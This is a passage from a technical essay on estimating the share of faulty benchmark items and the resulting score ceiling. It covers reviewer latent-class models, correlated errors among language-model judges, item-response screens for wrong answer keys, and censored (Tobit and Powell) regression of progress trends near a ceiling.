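Shared false alarms raise the estimate instead. If all the reviewers hold a misconception that makes them treat 20 valid items like bad ones, the estimate rises to 12% and the estimated ceiling is 2 points too low.

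Reviewers can also violate the independence assumption even if they share no misconceptions. Suppose half of the 100 bad items have obvious faults, which each reviewer catches 95% of the time, and the other half have subtle faults, which each catches 25% of the time. A bad item that one reviewer misses is probably subtle, so the others are likely to miss it too. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that a given reviewer is equally likely to catch any bad item. Fitted to these flags, it estimates ε at only 5.6% and sensitivity at 92%, when the true figures are 10% and 60%.

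Several extensions give each item its own difficulty. A well-known one, GLAD, sets a reviewer's chance of being right at 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the reviewer's skill and β is large for easy items and near zero for hard ones. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how sharply each item separates good reviewers from poor ones and how easy its category is to guess. Richer models need either more verdicts per item or stronger assumptions in their place.

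Models based on item response theory can also reduce the amount of data needed when the verdicts are ratings on a scale. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proves that for such ratings Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, because it estimates a full table of error probabilities for each judge. With yes-or-no flags, the table has only two free entries, so most of that advantage disappears.

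Four or more reviewers make it possible to test whether their errors are dependent. Four reviewers provide 15 independent pieces of data for estimating nine unknowns, which leaves six to check the fit. Walter and Irwig warn that this test has little power and that a poor fit may have other causes. The test can't detect a type of error that every reviewer always misses. Walter and Irwig also note that when two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are and makes a third who works differently look worse. In the X-ray data, the second radiologist had the highest estimated error rates, possibly because the other two shared errors.

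### Language models as reviewers

Language models are cheap enough for an auditor to use a dozen on every item. Each model typically solves the question and compares its answer with the key. If several models make the same mistake as the item's author, they all pass a bad item, and if they share a mistake on a valid item, they all flag it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against one third by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, so choosing the best model from each developer doesn't produce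 independent reviewers.

But both leaderboards use MMLU questions, and wrong keys may account for some of this agreement. Two models that correctly answer B when the key lists C are counted as making the same error. Such cases make up a larger share of better models' recorded errors, which could also explain part of the link between accuracy and correlation. Kim and colleagues' figures are therefore probably too high as a measure of shared mistakes, though it is hard to say by how much.

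Later studies found strong correlations on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges that classified 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the usual formula for the effective number of independent votes,

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

with k = 9 judges and a correlation of ρ = 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model managed 90.5%.

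Asking one model many times is even worse. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether a response agreed with a reference answer, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, ten verdicts from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it every time, so the ten verdicts on most items were unanimous. An estimate that assumes the verdicts are independent would therefore put the model's accuracy close to perfect.

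The standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from human labels every time. Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts, which requires at least five verdicts per item. On the balanced data, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value 90% of the time. The improved model still underestimated the total error rate when the correlation was very high. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate of 25%, its estimate was about 6%.

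Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that small changes, such as rewording the prompt or switching models, could shift the results of language-model labelling by 12 to 85 percentage points. If an audit uses one model with one prompt, a minor rewording of that prompt may therefore give a quite different share of bad items.

### A small sample that experts check thoroughly

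The most reliable protection against shared errors is to have better-informed people examine a random sample of items in depth, including items that nobody flagged. In the blind-spot example, about 798 of the 1,000 items have no flags. The fitted model implies that fewer than one of them is bad, but 26 are. If experts check 150 of these items at random, they can expect to find about 5 bad ones, and the chance of finding none is below 1%. Scaling the 5 up to all 798 items adds about 26 bad items to the roughly 70 that the model estimated, which raises ε from 7% to 9.6%. The new estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but it is enough to show that the original was too low. The method works only if the experts don't share the blind spot, so they need time to solve the problems themselves and access to sources that the first reviewers lacked.

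Zhang and Martinez tested a similar idea on real data. They revealed the human labels for 10% of the items (10 to 15 per dataset) and let the improved model use them. In the 35 settings where the judges did better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 to 2.7 points. They chose the labelled items to match the true proportions of right and wrong responses, so a simple random sample would have helped less. The labels also didn't help the model identify which of the remaining responses were correct. An auditor can therefore use a small labelled sample to correct the estimate of ε, but not to get a trustworthy list of items to repair or delete.

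### When there is no hidden right answer

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that when reviewers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This is reasonable for an arithmetic slip in an answer key, and for an ambiguous question if every careful reader can see the ambiguity. The assumption fails when competent experts still disagree about an item after discussing it, because there is then no underlying fact about whether the item is bad.

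More reviewers make the problem worse in such a case. Suppose ten reviewers with the error rates from the main example examine an item and five flag it. Five flags are very unlikely for a valid item if false alarms are independent and occur 5% of the time, so the model gives a 98% probability that the item is bad, even though the experts are evenly split. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks that have one truth for all annotators from tasks in which each annotator may have a different but legitimate one, and proposes a statistical check of which description fits a dataset better. Estimating "the" correct label makes sense only for the first kind of task.

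For the second kind, an analyst can work with the distribution of labels instead. If pᵢ(y) is the share of people who would give item i the label y, then a model that must choose one label, and whose key is the label of one randomly chosen person, can do no better than

ceiling = average over items of the largest pᵢ(y)

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In a typical split, 62% chose "entailment", 25% "neutral" and 13% "contradiction". If the key for this item is one random person's label, the best possible model matches it 62% of the time. That rises to 72% if the key is the majority label of three people, with ties broken at random, and to almost 100% if it is the majority label of 100 people. The same opinions can therefore produce different ceilings,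 depending on how the benchmark's makers turn them into a key.

Estimating these shares takes many people per item. With only three labels, the most common one has an average share of 71% on Kohli's item, so using the raw shares would put the ceiling 9 points too high. Texts in GoEmotions average 3.4 labels each. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* estimates the ceiling for sorting them into seven broad classes at about 74% from the raw shares and 61% with a method that corrects for small samples.

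Kohli trained models on label distributions from different numbers of people. About ten people per item gave most of the improvement in matching the overall distribution, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50. These numbers come from one three-way task and concern training rather than ceilings, but they are well above the three to five labels per item that most benchmarks collect. Language models are a poor substitute for the missing human labels, and Camuffo and colleagues advise against using them where expert disagreement is itself meaningful.

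## Finding bad items from the pattern of model answers

Expert reviewers are expensive, but most popular benchmarks already have pass/fail records for dozens of AI models, and these can help identify bad items. Stronger models pass a valid item more often than weaker ones do, so an item that strong models fail and weak ones pass is worth rechecking.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes an item from AIR-Bench, a test of how models handle harmful requests. The item, meant to test for negative stereotypes, asks in heavy slang for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) and tech entrepreneur. Models that missed the slang wrote stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request.

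### The curve of a single item

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel use its four-parameter version in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. With letters chosen to avoid a clash with earlier formulas, the chance that a model of ability θ passes an item is

P(θ) = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−k(θ − h)))

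The difficulty h is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two limits, and the discrimination k sets how steep the curve is there. The lower limit g is the pass rate of a very weak model, which is 25% for guessing among four options. The upper limit u is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model. Psychometricians added u to allow for careless mistakes by able test-takers, so u should be close to 1 on a valid item.

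A wrong key changes u. If a key marks one of the three wrong options at random, a model that misses the right answer matches the key a third of the time, so its recorded pass rate is (1 − P)/3. For the valid curve (g = 0.25, u = 1), this equals 0.25 − 0.25/(1 + exp(−k(θ − h))), which is the same four-parameter curve with the same difficulty and discrimination but with u = 0. The table shows the recorded pass rates for k = 2.

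| Item | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, medium difficulty (h = 0, u = 1) | 26% | 34% | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Valid, very hard (h = 3, u = 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| Two defensible answers (h = 0, u = 0.5) | 25% | 28% | 38% | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong key (h = 0, u = 0) | 25% | 22% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Simpler IRT models fix u at 1, so the fault affects another parameter instead. The estimated discrimination turns negative or, if the software doesn't allow negative values, the estimated difficulty rises until the item looks impossibly hard.

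Only the scores in the last row fall as ability rises. Scores on the ambiguous item still rise, so a search for falling curves will miss it unless strong models agree on the reading that the key marks wrong. A grader that passes everything is even harder to find, because it produces a flat line at 100%, as an easy item does.

### Three screens

Truong and colleagues looked for items whose pass rates fall as ability rises, without fitting a curve to each item. They started from the common practice of reporting only a model's average score, which makes sense if the average captures all the information the results contain about the model's ability. They show that every item must then follow the same rising curve, shifted only by its difficulty. Two pass rates that both rise with ability can't be negatively correlated across models, so an item violates the assumption if models that pass it tend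 to fail other items.

They took results for 40 to 91 models from the public leaderboard HELM and flagged the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations in each of nine benchmarks. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals, a native Thai speaker, a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment and one of AIR-Bench's creators. The headline figure of "up to 84%" precision (the share of flagged items that are bad) comes from the best of the nine benchmarks, where reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct option. The GSM8K reviewer found 16 faulty items that Vendrow and colleagues' revision had missed.

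The assumption that all items measure a single ability can fail. If items draw on different skills, two valid items may be negatively correlated. This is a particular risk for a safety test such as AIR-Bench, since a more capable model isn't necessarily more cautious.

To save the experts' time, Truong and colleagues also tried a language model, OpenAI's o1, as a first reviewer of 100 GSM8K items. It saw each question, the key and several models' responses. Humans judged about 30 items invalid, 28 of them because of problems with the grader. The reported precision of 98% doesn't fit these numbers, because with 30 invalid items a single false alarm would lower precision to 97%. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. The trial mainly tested whether o1 could recognise "15.0" and "15" as the same answer, which is much easier than finding a wrong key in virology.

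Land and Bikel fitted the full curve on a larger scale, running 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice versions of GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH's competition problems. The other four were preference benchmarks, in which a model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. They first removed 137 items without a clear most popular answer and 1,685 on which all the generative models agreed, since an item with no variation has no curve. They estimated the models' abilities from items that broadly followed the overall ranking, so that bad items wouldn't distort the scale, and then held those estimates fixed.

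Reading u straight off the fitted curves worked less well than they hoped. Most items had a u of almost exactly 1, which gave no way to rank them, and the fitting software sometimes settled on a poor solution. One mislabelled item came out with a harmless-looking u of 0.73. They therefore fitted each item twice, once with u forced to 1 and once with u forced to 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the data:

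Δℓ = ℓ(u = 0) − ℓ(u = 1)

ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive Δℓ means the item looks more like the last row of the table than the first. Δℓ was positive for 874 items.

To check the flags, they had GPT-5.4 read arguments for and against each key and classify the item as correct, mislabelled or subjective. Excluding subjective items, it classified 98% of the top 100 and 95% of the top 200 as mislabelled. It classified 81% of all 874 flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. In one preference item, the key favours a response claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. In another, both responses correctly find an angle of 37°, but the key accepts only the shorter one.

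The third screen, which needs no curve, flags questions on which the models all give the same answer and the key lists another. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. All 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

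One disputed question asks what happens when Americans import a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both net exports and GDP fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the standard textbook result, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Panel size matters more for curves than for unanimous votes. In Land and Bikel's data, precision in the top 100 items was 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. With seven models, counting how many disagreed with the key did slightly better, at 75%. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

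### From flagged items to ε

High precision shows that a screen rarely wastes a reviewer's time, but not how many bad items it missed. The bad-item share is

ε = Fp + (1 − F)q

where F is the share of items flagged, p the precision among them, and q the share of bad items among the unflagged. In Land and Bikel's data, F is 4.6% and p is 81%, so the flagged items contribute 3.7 points to ε. If q were zero, ε would be 3.7%. With their q of 3% it is 6.6%, and with a q of 10% it would be 13.2%, all at the same precision. By these figures, the screen caught about 708 bad items and missed about 549.

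There are so many unflagged items that even a small error rate in checking them changes the estimate substantially. If GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 2% of valid items, q would be about 1% rather than 3%, and ε about 4.7%. The calculation also leaves out items on which all the models agreed.

Yue and Vance could measure how much their screen missed because experts working on MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. The 12 models had unanimously contradicted only 34 of the 85 original keys, or 40%. If the screen also caught 40% of the wrong keys elsewhere, the 63 it found would mean about 158 in total, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions instead of 1.2%. Sampling error in the 40% alone gives a range of about 2.3% to 3.9%. The true number may be lower if some of the 85 corrections were mistaken, and ε would be higher because it also includes ambiguous questions.

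Requiring unanimity misses so many wrong keys because a single model that matches the wrong key keeps the item from being flagged. If each of 12 independent models had only a 7% chance of matching the wrong key, at least one would do so on 58% of the items with wrong keys.

On a benchmark without an earlier expert review, the auditor has to estimate q from a random sample of unflagged items, as in the SWE-Bench Pro example. If q is 3%, a sample of 200 items gives ε to within about 2.3 percentage points, and getting within 1 point takes about 1,000 items. An auditor can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from items that narrowly missed being flagged, where bad items are probably more common, and weighting the results accordingly. Dawid–Skene-type latent-class models can then correct for the experts' errors.

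### When the models share the mistake

AI models learn from much of the same text, so they may agree on a wrong answer. If an auditor changes the key to match that answer, the models get undeserved credit. Suppose a test of 1,000 items has 30 wrong keys. Today's models all answer these 30 items correctly, but they share a misconception that makes them fail 10 valid items. They pass the other 960. A screen for items where every model disagrees with the key therefore flags 40. The next table compares today's models with a later one that answers everything correctly.

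| | Original key | Correct key | All 40 keys changed to the consensus | All 40 items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Better later model | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Changing the answer key to match the consensus makes the better model look like a step backwards. Deleting the disputed items is less harmful, but it removes the only valid items that separate the two models, which creates a difficulty ceiling.

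How often a disputed key is really wrong depends on how hard the test is. Let w be the chance that the whole panel agrees on the right answer to an item with a wrong key, and e the chance that it agrees on the same wrong answer to a valid item. The share of disputes in which the key is at fault is then

εw / (εw + (1 − ε)e)

With ε = 3% and w = 40%, roughly the values for MMLU, this share is 93% if e is 0.1% and 38% if e is 2%. MMLU is easy for current models, so e is small and nearly all the disputes come from errors in the key. On harder tests, the same pattern of answers is much weaker evidence of a key error.

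*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers from language models all agreed. According to the answer key, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three standard tests, and 79% were wrong on MedXpertQA, an expert-level test. If wrong keys explained the 79%, at least 23% of all MedXpertQA questions would need to have wrong keys, so many of the errors were probably the models' own. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for only 65 of the 107.

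Mistakes that models share can have a traceable source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions about official texts whose first published version contained an error that was later corrected. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 45% followed the erroneous one. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. One of these questions concerns an EU regulation on plastics in contact with food, where the corrected text makes a certain test mandatory and the original did not. If a benchmark included this question with the correct key, all five models would disagree with the key.

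Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond items it fitted. Judging the questions takes expert knowledge, so they had assumed every key was correct and counted all six flags as false alarms. On these items, weak models seemed to guess while stronger ones converged on a plausible distractor, a wrong option designed to attract people who half understand the subject. Accuracy on such an item falls as models get stronger, just as it does when the key is wrong, and may rise again only when a still stronger model avoids the distractor. Some of the six keys may still be wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three GPQA Diamond items, of which one had independent support for a wrong key, one was ambiguous and one merely repeated a distractor.

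### Breaking the circle

Blind expert review is the most widely applicable remedy. The expert sees each question with both answers in random order, without knowing which is the key, and some undisputed items are mixed in as controls. The MMLU study comes close to this for some of its results, because MMLU-Redux's experts rejected 34 of the 63 wrong keys without having seen the 12 models' answers. The models' agreement therefore can't have influenced them. Land and Bikel's 95% comes from using one strong model to judge items that strong models dispute, with a prompt that identified the key. They found that removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that GPT-5.4 shares with the other 113 models.

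Experts can share the models' misconceptions, so it helps to give them the original source. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked the exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question.

A panel drawn from several developers is a weaker safeguard, because models often make the same mistakes. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that models with similar scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA can still disagree substantially. But *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that two models that both missed a question about an image picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, against 26–27% by chance. As with Kim and colleagues' figures, wrong keys may account for some of this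 overlap. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such overlap to shared training text and similar training objectives, which a change of developer does little to remove. Land and Bikel excluded models with nearly duplicate results and still concede that they had fewer than 114 independent respondents.

When a model rewrites an answer key, the new key can also favour other models from the same family. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used a Llama model to rebuild the lists of acceptable answers for 299 questions. The new lists accepted a model's most frequent answer on 9–28% of the items it had originally failed, and the rate was highest for other Llama models. Part of the increase is legitimate, because many of the new lists allowed more phrasings, but the advantage for Llama models is the effect that critics fear.

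Asking the models to reconsider helps only if they get new information. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the researchers supplied retrieved documents containing evidence against the consensus, the models abandoned 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones.

In mathematics, a formal proof can settle a dispute over an answer, and for some problems a much simpler check is enough. Neither method helps with medicine or law. If a computer verifies a Lean proof of the models' answer, it doesn't matter how many of the models share training data. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question, and an ambiguous question may have several faithful translations. The extra pair in Omni-MATH's divisibility problem needs no formal proof, because anyone can confirm it by dividing 85 by 17.

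Flagged items can also help identify models that agree with wrong keys. Land and Bikel included six reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. On the flagged preference items, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Only about a fifth of all flagged items were valid, so valid items can't account for this. If a tenth of a test's keys are wrong, a model that agrees with those keys 40 percentage points more often would score 4 points higher overall.

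The model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have included the benchmark items or close variants. The developers may also have chosen between versions of the model by benchmark score, which would favour versions that reproduce the answer keys' errors. Land and Bikel couldn't distinguish between these explanations because the training data isn't public.

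## Censored regression and what it can recover

An audit that estimates ε also estimates the ceiling, which an analyst can then allow for when fitting a trend. The usual tool is the Tobit model, a regression for outcomes recorded exactly only up to a known limit. Tobin (1958) introduced it in economics, in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*. Amemiya explains in *Tobit Models* that Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which cannot be negative. Tobin's limit was a floor and a benchmark's is a ceiling, but the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. Enami and Mullahy (2008) note in *Tobit at Fifty* that the name "Tobit" came later.

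### The latent score and the recorded score

The model separates two quantities. The latent score y* is what an AI model would get if the test had no upper limit, and the recorded score y is what appears on the leaderboard. If c is the ceiling,

y = min(y*, c)

The latent score follows a straight line over time, plus an error:

y* = a + bt + e

Here t is the date or number of the release, b is the pace of progress, and e is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

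Censored regression makes sense only if the latent score means something. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, distinguish a ceiling effect, where the top score stands in for some higher value, from a performance asymptote, where the top score is the highest value a person can really reach. Which one applies to a benchmark depends on the question. Passing every valid item fully answers what share of grade-school word problems a model can solve. The same result gives only a lower bound on mathematical ability, which is the case censored regression is meant for.

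To fit the line, the analyst looks for the values of a, b and τ that make the recorded scores as probable as possible. A score below the ceiling contributes the height of the normal curve at that score:

(1/τ) × φ((y − a − bt)/τ)

where φ is the standard normal density. A score at the ceiling shows only that y* was at least c, which means that e was at least c − a − bt. It therefore contributes the whole upper tail of the curve:

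1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The likelihood is the product of these terms over all the scores. A line that passes far below the ceiling at a date when the recorded score was at the ceiling gets a tail probability near zero, while a line that passes far above it gets a probability near one and pays no penalty for the distance.

Dropping the scores at the ceiling is not a substitute for censored regression, because it turns censoring into truncation, in which the sample represents only part of the population. Greene's *Limited Dependent Variables* gives the example of studies that cover only incomes above or below a poverty line. Suppose the ceiling is 95, the line predicts 94 and τ is 2. A score stays in the data only if its error is below +1, so the remaining scores average about 93, and the fitted line is too low near the top. The same bias arises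 if developers stop reporting a test once their models reach its ceiling.

### Five releases and a ceiling of 95

Suppose a developer releases five models whose latent scores rise by exactly 10 points each time, on a test with a ceiling of 95.

| Release | Latent score | Recorded score | Ordinary regression line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 86 |
| 4 | 100 | 95 | 92.5 |
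| 5 | 110 | 95 | 99 |

Ordinary regression on the recorded scores gives a slope of 6.5 points per release instead of 10. The best-fitting parabola has a slope that starts at 13.6 points per release and falls to −0.6. An analyst using either fit would report a slowdown that didn't happen.

The Tobit model treats the last two scores as "at least 95". A line with a slope of 10 passes through the first three scores and lies above 95 for the other two, so it fits all five. The analyst has to supply τ in this example, because the three exact scores lie on a line and give no information about the size of the errors. If τ is 2, the line with a slope of 10 is more than 200 times as likely as the ordinary regression line, which misses the first and third scores by 3 and 4 points and predicts a fourth score below the ceiling. The best Tobit slope is then 10.03. If τ is 5, the best slope rises to 10.8,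 because the ceiling is only one standard deviation below the slope-10 line at release 4, and a steeper line makes a score at the ceiling more probable.

Now suppose the analyst believes the answer key is perfect and sets the ceiling at 100. No recorded score is at 100, so the model treats both 95s as exact measurements. The Tobit model becomes an ordinary regression, and the slope returns to 6.5. Censored regression therefore can't replace an audit, and ε has to be estimated first.

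Setting the limit too low does less damage than setting it too high. If the analyst sets it at 88, the scores of 90, 95 and 95 all become "at least 88", and only two exact scores remain. With a τ of 2, the slope is about 10.7, which is less accurate than before but much better than 6.5. Treating an exact score as a lower bound is legitimate because it discards information without adding anything false. When an audit gives an interval for the ceiling, such as the 87.6% to 92.4% in the earlier three-reviewer example, the lower end is the safer limit.

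### Beyond the ceiling

The Tobit line recovers the right slope for the last two releases because it assumes one slope for all five. To see how much the last two scores contribute on their own, we can let the pace change to a new value g after release 3. The table shows the probability that both later scores reach the ceiling of 95, again with a τ of 2.

| Points per release after release 3 (g) | Latent scores of releases 4 and 5 | Probability that both reach 95 |
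|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 and 90 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 92 and 94 | 2% |
| 5 | 95 and 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 and 110 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 110 and 130 | nearly 100% |

Two scores at the ceiling are strong evidence against a complete halt at 90 but weak evidence against progress at half the old pace, and they hardly distinguish an unchanged pace from a doubled one. The likelihood keeps rising slowly as the pace g grows, so there is no best estimate of g, only a rough lower limit. Someone who fits a single Tobit line and reports that progress "continued at 10 points per release" is assuming that the earlier trend continued. The fit can't test for an acceleration, because releases 4 and 5 would have had the same recorded scores if progress had sped up.

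*Scalable Variable Selection and Model Averaging for Latent Regression Models* (2025) proves that, with deliberately uninformative priors, a Bayesian Tobit analysis has a valid answer only if at least two observations are uncensored. In the example, every score after release 3 is censored, so anything a Bayesian analyst concludes about the upper range of g comes from the prior.

The Tobit line assumes steady progress beyond the ceiling, but other assumptions are possible. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a setting in which every new model solves every item it is given. Accuracy cannot distinguish the new models, so the study's baseline forecast gives each of them the average capability of the earlier models, which amounts to assuming no progress. Scores at the ceiling cannot show which assumption is better.

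### Normal errors and Powell's medians

A Tobit model needs normally distributed errors for its estimated slope to converge on the true one as the data grow, whereas ordinary regression does not. A score at the ceiling enters the likelihood only through the tail of the error distribution, so assuming the wrong tail biases the slope. Powell (1984), in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*, cites calculations of this bias for several common non-normal distributions and notes that the estimates also go wrong if the spread of the errors varies between observations. Collecting more data does not remove either problem.

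Benchmark scores probably violate the assumption of equal errors. On a 200-item test, the standard error from sampling is 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 1.7 points at 94%. Developers also test their models with different prompts and time limits, which adds more error to some scores than to others.

Powell's alternative uses medians, which survive censoring because censoring doesn't change the order of the scores. Suppose five runs of a model have latent scores of 85, 91, 94, 99 and 106, with a mean of 95 and a median of 94. With a ceiling of 95, the recorded scores are 85, 91, 94, 95 and 95. The mean falls to 92, but the median is still 94. In general, the recorded median equals the latent median if that is below the ceiling, and equals the ceiling otherwise, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

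Powell's estimator therefore looks for the line that minimises

Σ |y − min(a + bt, c)|

This is the sum of the distances between the recorded scores and the line, after cutting the line off at the ceiling. In the five-release example, only the line with a slope of 10 has a sum of zero, so the estimator gets the right answer without a value for τ. The ordinary regression line has a sum of 10.

The method still requires knowing the ceiling. With c set at 100, every slope from 7.5 to 10 has a best-fitting line with the same sum, so the estimate is no longer unique. The method also doesn't help beyond the ceiling, because wherever the line lies above c, the term in the sum is |y − c|, which doesn't depend on the slope. Powell points out that the estimator in effect uses only the observations for which the line lies below the ceiling, and that there have to be enough of them.

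*Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity* (2000) reports that the procedure had failed in certain applications because of this requirement. The sum can also have several local minima, so a quick search may stop at the wrong line. Bilias, Florios and Skouras (2019) reanalysed three datasets with an exact algorithm and found that widely used approximate algorithms can lead to wrong conclusions, although they still consider the estimator useful. An exact search is easy with a handful of AI releases. Sample size is the greater difficulty, because Powell's guarantees hold for large samples and a frontier trend on one benchmark may consist of ten scores.

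Economists have also developed checks on the Tobit assumptions. One compares the share of observations below the limit with the share the fitted model predicts. *Testing identifying assumptions in Tobit Models* (2024) proposes another, designed to detect every violation that could show up in the data. With ten scores, such tests would detect only the largest violations, so an analyst might learn more by fitting both the Tobit line and Powell's and checking whether they agree.

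### Simulations from psychology

Psychologists have studied ceilings for longer than AI researchers have, since people also reach the maximum score on easy tests. Wang and colleagues simulated 200 people taking the same test five times, with true scores that rose on average in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5. They then capped the scores at one of three ceilings and fitted ordinary growth curves, with 500 repetitions.

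| Ceiling | People at the ceiling on the fifth test | Estimated total gain (true gain 5.00) | Repetitions in which the analysis correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | 0% |

With the lowest ceiling, a steady gain of 1.25 per test appeared to shrink from 1.2 to 0.75, and the statistical test for curvature favored a curved model every time. A Tobit version of the growth model estimated the total gain at 5.00 with every ceiling, and its estimates varied only slightly more than those from uncensored data. Deleting the people who reached the ceiling, or treating their top scores as missing, still gave biased results.

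The ceiling also created a false link between starting level and progress. The true correlation was zero, but the ordinary analysis estimated it at −0.60 with the lowest ceiling, because those who started high soon reached the ceiling. On a saturated AI benchmark, the same effect would make weaker developers seem to be catching up with the leaders even if the true gap stayed constant.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on 608 adults who tried to recall 12 words in four successive trials. By the fourth trial, 44% of those under 40 recalled all 12, compared with 16% of those aged 60 and over. In an ordinary analysis, the youngest of the three age groups improved least, by 3.57 words compared with 3.81 for the oldest. With the Tobit model, the youngest group improved most, by 4.30 words compared with 3.96 for the oldest.

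Newer simulations show that even a modest share of top scores can bias a comparison. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, compared the average scores of the same simulated people before and after a change. With 100 people, and scores that varied 1.5 times as much on the second occasion, ignoring the ceiling made the estimated difference 44% too small when 10% of people were at the ceiling on the first occasion, and 72% too small when 30% were. Because scores rose between the two occasions, more people would be at the ceiling the second time, about 34% and 54% respectively under Wang and Li's settings.

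Ignoring the ceiling also produced false differences. When the true averages were equal but the spreads differed, and 30% of people were at the ceiling, the ordinary test reported a significant difference in 46% of simulations instead of the intended 5%. With 500 people instead of 100, the rate rose to 99%, because a larger sample reduces the estimate's uncertainty but not its bias. The Tobit estimates were nearly unbiased throughout.

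These results somewhat overstate how well the Tobit model works. In both studies the researchers generated normally distributed true scores and gave the model the correct ceiling, so its assumptions held exactly. Wang and colleagues warn that the model could fail with a different distribution. They also remark that the ceiling is often easy to know because a test's maximum score is known. That is true of a word list but not of a benchmark with an unknown share of bad items. In small samples the fitting procedure may also fail to converge. In Wang and Li's more complicated regressions, one version failed to converge in up to 19% of simulations and on their real dataset of 96 people.

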